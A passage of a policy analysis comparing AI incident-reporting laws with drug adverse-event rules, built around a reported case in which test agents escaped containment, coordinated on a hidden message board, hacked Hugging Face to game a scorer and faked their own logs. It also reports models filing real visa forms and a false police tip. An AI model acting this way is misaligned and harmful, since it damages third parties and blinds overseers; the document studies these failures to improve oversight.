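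The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, so the regulator may have only the developer's account of the cause.

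### What the federal government asks for

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Broader laws cover some incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its product as safe. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no one outside the company is affected.

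In late September 2026, the White House began to address this without a new law. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding.

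In October the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Despite its wording, the announcement does not by itself create a legal duty to disclose.

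The day after that appointment, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromises measures its operator had set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if someone else tricked the agent into misbehaving.

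This definition is far broader than California's. For example, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Episodes in May and August 2026 produced 20 incomplete visa applications in total. No one was hurt, and the department processed none of the applications. SB 53 would therefore almost certainly not require a report, but Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a control incident.

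The practices also cover near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The agencies provide channels for sharing what they learn.

A company may hesitate to write all this down because a frank account of what its engineers knew, and when, could help someone suing it as much as it helps a regulator. The US drug rule states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. SB 53 has no such clause. It exempts reports from public records requests, but that would not necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White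 House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

The federal practices could still gain legal force through the states. California can let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own reporting rule if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. Even a guidance document can qualify. A developer that chose this option but failed to meet the federal standard would be breaking California law.

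### Whistleblower clauses

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The second ground covers a developer's failure to send a required report, even if the employee can't show that anyone was in danger. Helen Ge had no such law to rely on in her case against Takeda.

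The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and, strangely, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and would be the first to know if one was missing.

If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but the law offers no reward.

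Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. Directors do not see accusations against themselves.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's own clause does not cover contractors. Ge was a contract physician, so the clause would not protect someone in her position at an AI company, such as a contractor who reviews a model's logs.

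Illinois copied most of this clause and sensibly added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it left out California's rules on proof, court orders and legal fees. Its act also does not create a right to sue, so a covered employee who was fired would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. The act exempts employees' reports "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower clause is in section 20, which seems to be a drafting mistake.

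New York's amended law has no whistleblower clause. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the existing Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It bans retaliation, makes the employer justify any harm to someone who reported, and in some circumstances protects people who go to the press. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone working outside the EU, such as an engineer in San Francisco.

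### How California narrowed its law

SB 53 was stricter until shortly before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Among other things, they:

- limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
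- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is a fair description of the protections contractors got, but it is too strong for those given to employed safety researchers, who get favourable rules of proof and quick access to a judge.

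The best practical argument for the narrower text is that a broader one might not have become law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which included a 72-hour reporting deadline, annual audits and penalties based on the cost of a model's computing, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Anthropic supported SB 53, but even after the amendments, two industry groups opposed it and three others wanted further changes. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

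There is also an argument for starting small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as collecting structured information first, so that later regulation can be based on evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

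This is a good reason not to dictate how companies build their models, but it does little to justify narrowing what they report. A state that wants evidence about AI incidents won't get much by asking only about disasters and one type of deception. The Carnegie report itself says California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

California could broaden its definition considerably before it received too many reports, because it has only a few frontier developers. A broad definition did produce too many reports for the FDA's cancer office, but that office was dealing with a large number of trials.

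### The AI laws compared with drug reporting

The table compares the four AI laws with the US rules for drugs on the market. A dash means the law has no such provision.

| | US drugs | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One serious, unexpected event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incident, including one death |
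| Day zero | Company or its contractor receives the information | Developer discovers the incident | Developer decides, or reasonably believes, it occurred | Developer reasonably believes it occurred | Developer learns its model was involved (code) |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days (code) |
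| Duty to search | Review information from any source | — | — | — | Keep track of incidents |
| Inspection power | FDA examines records on site | — | — | — | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Heaviest penalty | Prosecution or loss of approval | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Publication | Individual reports | Yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly summary from 2028 | Yearly summary from 2029 | — |
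| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for stopping false claims | Risk staff | — | Risk staff | Staff and contractors |

The most important gaps are in the rows on searching and inspection, where all three states have a dash. Each state's deadline starts only when the developer knows about an incident, and none of the laws directly requires it to look for one. A company that rarely checks its logs could therefore overlook serious incidents and still meet every deadline. Roche's 80,000 unassessed patient reports suggest that a company can do this without intending to hide anything.

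State officials would also have trouble finding an incident that a developer knew about and didn't report. An attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but first needs a reason to suspect one. Illinois's auditors might provide that reason from 2028. All three states let members of the public report incidents, which will help with harm that people can see, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a model that deceives its developer inside the company's own systems.

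The publication row has only one dash, but the yearly summaries listed in the other cells will provide limited information. Anyone can search the FDA's database for a drug by name and read individual reports about it, but the state summaries will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to look up a particular AI model.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers better than US drug law does, at least for the staff they cover. Both states also depend on whistleblowers more, because they have no inspections and an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a developer didn't send a report. New York has neither inspections nor a whistleblower clause of its own.

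## The Hugging Face breach: an AI incident outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to find out. A California official later said that the state's reporting law, SB 53, did not cover the breach.

An agent is a running copy of an AI model that can act by itself, for example by writing and running code. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of them to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. It wanted to measure their full abilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways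 to cheat, and their search led them to other companies' systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells, for the rest.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date of Hugging Face's report comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

- **12 May:** during a training run, an agent leaves a note on an internal OpenAI server, asking other agents for a missing file. The server gradually becomes a message board.
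- **26 May:** agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices.
- **26 June:** agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the server.
- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue.
- **4 July:** the agents' heavy use crashes the server.
- **5 and 6 July:** staff find evidence of the takeover and rebuild the server.
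- **7 July:** cybersecurity tests resume.
- **8 July:** agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it.
- **19 July:** another security alert leads OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.
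- **29 July:** Hugging Face publishes a technical report.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and a group of outside researchers publish theirs.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

At least two groups of employees saw part of the problem in time. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The staff who handled the June alert also worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

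The agents in ExploitGym, a hacking test, were supposed to attack practice targets, not OpenAI's own server. The decision on 27 June not to stop the test is still easy to understand, because someone who traces suspicious activity to a hacking test might conclude that the test is working.

After the outage, staff blocked the weakness they had found, revoked the agents' passwords and warned the company that makes the server's software. These were sensible responses to a software fault. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests restarting, which suggests that OpenAI had closed one route to the internet without asking why its agents were looking for one.

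There was also an earlier sign on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, when agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run used other people's leaked login tokens to write files to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it's unclear whether the team that noticed the forbidden internet access knew about the May incident.

The OpenAI team made its observation in late May, nearly six weeks before the July outage, but the leaders handling the outage still didn't have all the relevant information. A drug company could not have treated what such a team knew as separate from what its leaders knew, because the FDA's reporting deadline runs even if nobody has told the safety department.

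OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." That is fair, although the signals are much easier to pick out now. A company that runs huge numbers of experiments will see plenty of strange behaviour, most of which presumably leads nowhere. But the test environment's main purpose was to keep agents off the internet, so each unauthorised connection was a serious failure.

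### How OpenAI found out

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company, but as a worried customer asking whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security tool flagged some unusual requests while agents were still attacking OpenAI's own research systems. This alert didn't concern Hugging Face either, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords in files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

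California's lawyers give a different account in the lawsuit described below. They say OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's own account is that its alert started the investigation and Hugging Face's evidence then helped confirm the connection. Even by OpenAI's account, if the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert six days later, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server's name.

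OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its agents, but only one more to tell the public. A deadline that began on 20 July would therefore have covered the quick disclosure but missed the nine days before it.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the notes in which a model reasons about its task. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system after learning exactly what to look for, so it may do worse with behaviour nobody has seen before.

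OpenAI also now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue. The new rule would help in a similar case only if staff recognised that a genuine hacking test could also be an emergency.

### The outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

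The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they thought it would reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this. Many of the agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task but did it anyway.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back, partly to provide fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. Because there were more than a thousand very long records, much of the reading was done by AI agents that the researchers describe as often unreliable.

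OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The training incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The company could also remove non-public information from the published version. The researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

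The result is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's employees knew. OpenAI is the main source for the late-May observation, the June decision and the July discovery. At Roche, by contrast, government inspectors could ask for the company's records and interview its staff about how the reports had gone missing.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting researchers in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

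Still, as Platformer pointed out, nothing required OpenAI to publish this much detail. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions the agents received, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's. Even so, readers can learn more about this incident from the two August reports than they are likely to from California's anonymised yearly summaries.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

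On 10 August, Jonathan Snow told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Snow is a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports. The table compares the facts of the breach with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
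|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents took control of some OpenAI research systems | Any death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents | Any death or injury |
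| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Agents falsified parts of their own records | Arguably, a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three plainly don't apply, but this is largely luck, because they depend on what the agents happened to attack. If the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control, even though its failures in May and June would have been the same.

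The fourth is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

OpenAI could answer that the agents faked records to fool a scorer, not the people supervising them, which is a reasonable reading of their motives. But investigators use the same records to see what an agent did, so faking them weakens a developer's monitoring whatever the reason. OpenAI's better argument would be that a little faking does not make a catastrophe materially more likely, though this would be awkward for a company that has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

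Snow gave his view 16 days before the researchers published their findings on the faked records. His office may have known more than the public, but if it relied on what OpenAI had disclosed by then, it may not have properly considered the fourth category. That category would also require that the research model, or Sol, was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have covered a model acting autonomously in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the breach fell outside that bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after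 its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### When the deadline would have started

A broader definition would still have left open which day counts as day zero. SB 53 counts from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company could argue about whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The table assumes a law covering any serious failure to contain an agent, and shows when a report would have been due under California's 15-day limit and the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will use from January 2027.

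| Possible day zero | What someone at OpenAI knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | Agents were using a message board and the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal server | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

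If any employee's knowledge had counted, the first report would have been due at least a month before the attack. If only the leaders' understanding had counted, the state might not have received a report until three weeks after the attack ended. The choice of day zero matters more here than the choice between 72 hours and 15 days, but the time limit would still have made a difference in June. A report on the June alert would have been due before the server crashed under the 72-hour limit, and during the break-in under the 15-day limit.

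To file a report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done. That person might have asked whether anybody had seen such behavior before, and the team that noticed it in May could have answered. The report alone would not have stopped the agents, and a state office might have filed it without acting on it.

### Whether European rules cover an unreleased model

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover tests like this one, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

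The first of two good replies is that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. If Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI can't easily describe it as a model still awaiting release. The company could say the agents ran in a special test configuration without the usual safeguards, but they were still using Sol.

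Second, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and count the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. If the research model came from the same training run as a product on the market, the guidelines would support treating the two as one model. Public accounts describe the research model as similar in size to Sol, but that doesn't establish which training run it came from.

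The theft of code and passwords may also not be harmful enough to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does list serious cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day limit, counted from 20 July, would have meant a report to the EU's AI Office by 25 July, and a public blog post on 21 July would not have been a substitute.

Herbosch's view that OpenAI had to report the breach therefore seems right if Sol was on the market, but it would be much less certain if the research model had acted alone. The exemption makes sense for tests that stay in the laboratory, since regulators have little reason to supervise every failed experiment, but much less sense once a model being tested has broken into someone else's computers.

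### Other incidents

Hugging Face was not the only case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and examine their training data.

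Anthropic was also slow, taking about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. This was longer than OpenAI took to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach, probably because a false tip does not crash a server or lead the victim to announce an attack.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who counts them and what they include. Axios reported in September 2026 that tens of thousands of episodes were under review, many of them from adversarial tests, which try to make a model misbehave. Most had caused no known harm. A law requiring a separate report on each would overwhelm a small state office with uninformative reports, as happened to the FDA's cancer reviewers. But the large number of episodes doesn't justify reporting none of them, because someone has to separate the tests that went as planned from those that reached other people's systems.

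### Investigations and the California lawsuit

State attorneys general began asking questions within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led a group of 15 states that asked OpenAI to keep all relevant records and not to punish whistleblowers, and told it to stop the tests until it could show they were safe to run. For background on the attack, the office cited Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, which suggests that officials may rely on news coverage to learn about incidents that nobody has to report to them.

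On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Unlike a letter, a subpoena can force a company to answer.

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. No court has ruled on these claims.

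The complaint's most important allegation for reporting law is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. The state says its subpoenas produced mostly public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

If the figure is right, OpenAI alone had counted nearly twice as many incidents as METR had documented across several companies. The two counts are probably based on different definitions, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. Outsiders can't tell without the details, so the alleged refusal matters more than the total.

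OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson pointed to the two August reports and said that the company had notified the affected organisations and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. The spokesperson added that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

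That last point is fair, since METR's list covers several developers, but it doesn't address the complaint about the missing details. OpenAI could have been very open about the Hugging Face breach because the public already knew about it, and much less open about the other incidents.

California brought its case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. The state also wants a court order to stop the practices it considers unlawful, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

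The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using a general law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Investigations like these can uncover a lot, but they usually start after something has become public, so the FTC would have had little reason to ask about the message board in May.

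By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission gained its power to fine AI developers only on 2 August, after the breach, so it would have to decide whether it can penalise OpenAI for what happened in July. It would also have to decide whether the research exemption covers a test that escaped containment.

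## Which drug-reporting mechanisms would work for AI developers

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, the governor of California and several research groups proposed changes to the AI reporting laws. Most of them want developers to report more kinds of incident. The drug cases suggest that this will achieve little unless developers also have to look for incidents and somebody outside the company can check what they found.

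Three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended adverse event reporting, which is already used in drug regulation, for AI. Its reason was that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. The report presented adverse event reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release, which is also when drug companies' main reporting duties apply. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a scheme that began at release would not have covered them.

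### A broader trigger

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask the state to change the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wants SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, an incident would be conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

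The word "could" is a clear improvement, because the duty to report would no longer depend on whether anyone got hurt. But OpenAI's proposed definition covers little beyond its own last accident, the break-in at Hugging Face. The limit to third parties is a weakness, because it probably excludes the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server, which was the more useful warning. The definition also leaves out the false police tip and the visa applications that Anthropic's models sent, since the models didn't have to break through anyone's security to send them.

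In September, GovAI proposed a wider trigger for reporting that would cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or a company's internal use. It noted that the public had learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had attacked and developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting at the time.

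California's government published its own recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, Newsroom America reported in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). How much this helps will depend on the definition the legislature writes.

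A reportable incident will be harder to define for AI than for drugs. Doctors may disagree about what caused a patient's death, but they will agree that the patient died, whereas engineers can easily disagree about whether an incident happened at all. An odd burst of network traffic might be a near miss, a bug or a test going as planned. This may explain why METR counted far fewer incidents across the industry than California attributes to OpenAI alone.

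Drug regulators reduced this problem by making the first test very simple. A case is valid if it has a patient, a drug, an event and a reporter. A comparable test for AI could ask for four things:

- an identifiable model
- a record of what it did
- a limit that it broke
- a person or monitoring tool that noticed

The developer would need to have written the limit down beforehand, so that staff could not decide afterwards that the agent's action had been allowed. An agent that reached the internet from a test environment designed to keep it offline would qualify, whatever its motive and whether or not anyone thought a catastrophe had become more likely. Developers could respond by writing down fewer limits, but the state's baseline standards could prevent that by listing some that every developer must set.

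Drug companies don't have to send expedited reports of reactions that the label already lists, an exemption that would transfer badly to AI. Under the same rule, a developer could write that its model "may attempt to leave its test environment" and then stop sending prompt reports of escapes. Doctors who read a drug label can at least watch for the reaction or choose another drug, but a sentence in a developer's documents doesn't help a company whose servers the model attacks.

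### When the 15 days would start

The law would also have to specify when the reporting period starts. The table applies a 15-day limit to three possible starting dates for the Hugging Face breach, in which agents were inside the company's systems from 11 to 13 July.

| Day zero | What OpenAI could have reported | Report due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents misusing a server and the internet | Agents had escaped a limit on internet access | About 10 June | A month before the break-in |
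| 4 July: the server crashes | Agents had overloaded an internal server, and staff were finding out why | 19 July | Six days after the break-in ended |
| 20 July: OpenAI learns its agents were responsible | Agents had attacked another company | 4 August | Two weeks after OpenAI told the public |

The first choice would have produced a warning. The second would also have worked with a three-day limit, because the report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Under the third, the state would have received formal notice of something it could already have read in the news.

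The agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. No realistic reporting deadline could have helped once the attack began. A reporting rule can help with an attack this fast only if it covers the smaller failures that came first, which is the best argument for requiring developers to report near misses.

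The drug rule would start the clock in late May. That seems harsh on a company whose staff see strange behaviour every day. It would be fairer to start the clock when an employee or a monitoring tool records something with all four elements, even if nobody yet understands why it happened. The May team's observation would still have qualified.

It is better to count the reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident, and to make searching for incidents a separate duty. Counting from the incident itself would give developers a strong reason to search, but a developer that found a two-month-old escape would already be in breach and might decide to say nothing. California's SB 53 counts from discovery, although the Assembly's committee analysis described the limit as "within 15 days of the incident".

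Fifteen days is also too short for a full explanation. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it learned that its agents were responsible. The outside researchers' 91-page analysis came out the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). SB 53 should therefore require a follow-up report, as the drug rule does. Changing "may" to "must" in SB 53's clause on amended reports would be one of the easiest improvements.

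### A duty to search logs

Even if a drug company ignores its own records, some patients and doctors will report harms to the company or the regulator. But an AI incident inside a developer's systems may have no outside witness, and even a victim may not know whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, knew that AI agents were attacking it before it knew that they were OpenAI's. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

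AI developers can look for incidents much more thoroughly than drug companies can. A developer can record nearly everything its agents do in an internal test and have software read all of it, whereas a drug company can't check what happened to everyone who took its pills.

OpenAI's August request includes a duty to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Critics suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said smaller competitors may not have the systems or money to absorb the cost. OpenAI describes its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern is reasonable, but SB 53 applies only to companies that train models with enormous computing power. The work of monitoring also grows with the number of agents a company runs, so a small developer with few agents would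 have few logs to read.

A more serious difficulty is that monitoring misses things. Outside testers probed Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and OpenAI's later that year, for three weeks each. They found new vulnerabilities both times, according to METR's summaries. METR also warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour. Drug safety has no equivalent problem, because a drug can't alter a patient's medical notes. Agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own records, so developers need to store logs where the agents can't change them.

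GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Drug companies keep adverse event records for ten years. Keeping every agent's full log that long would be expensive, and logs of customers' conversations raise privacy problems. A law could start with logs from internal tests, which involve no customers, and require developers to keep ordinary logs for a short period and anything linked to an incident for a long one.

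Regulators could test how well a developer searches for incidents by planting fake ones in its logs. Suppose an inspector plants 100 and the company's monitor finds 70 of them. If the monitor also found 140 real incidents in the same logs, the true number was probably about 200, and the monitor missed about 60. The estimate assumes that the fakes are as hard to find as real incidents, but a clever agent may hide its behaviour better than an inspector can imitate. Even so, this test would measure missing reports better than anything the FDA has for drugs.

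### Expedited and periodic reports

If developers searched properly, they would find far more incidents than a state office could review individually. Drug law's two types of report would suit METR's proposal, described by The Decoder, to track every incident and investigate the worst in depth.

An expedited report could cover any case where an agent got outside the developer's systems without permission, someone copied a model's weights, or a model deceived the people monitoring it. It could also cover a large increase in how often a known failure occurs. Drug trial sponsors already have to report such increases. Developers would include contained near misses in a quarterly report. For behaviour that testers deliberately provoked and that stayed inside the test, they would report only a total.

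This split would have narrowly worked for OpenAI in May. Agents had reached the internet, so a report would have been due within days. If the agents had used only the message board on the internal server, the case would have gone into the report for April to June, which the state would have received in July at the earliest, perhaps after the attack. Quarterly reports are good for spotting trends, but a developer shouldn't be able to wait for one to report a failure it hasn't yet contained.

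The quarterly report should include the developer's number of agent runs, so that the state can work out how common escapes are. European drug companies can only estimate how many people took a medicine, but an AI developer can count its runs exactly. These figures could go into the quarterly risk summaries that large developers already send California.

Someone still has to decide which cases are urgent. Pfizer put suicides among Chantix users in periodic reports, and an AI developer would also be tempted to choose the slower route. Developers should therefore give the state at least one line on every near miss, so that it can ask for the full record of any that look misclassified.

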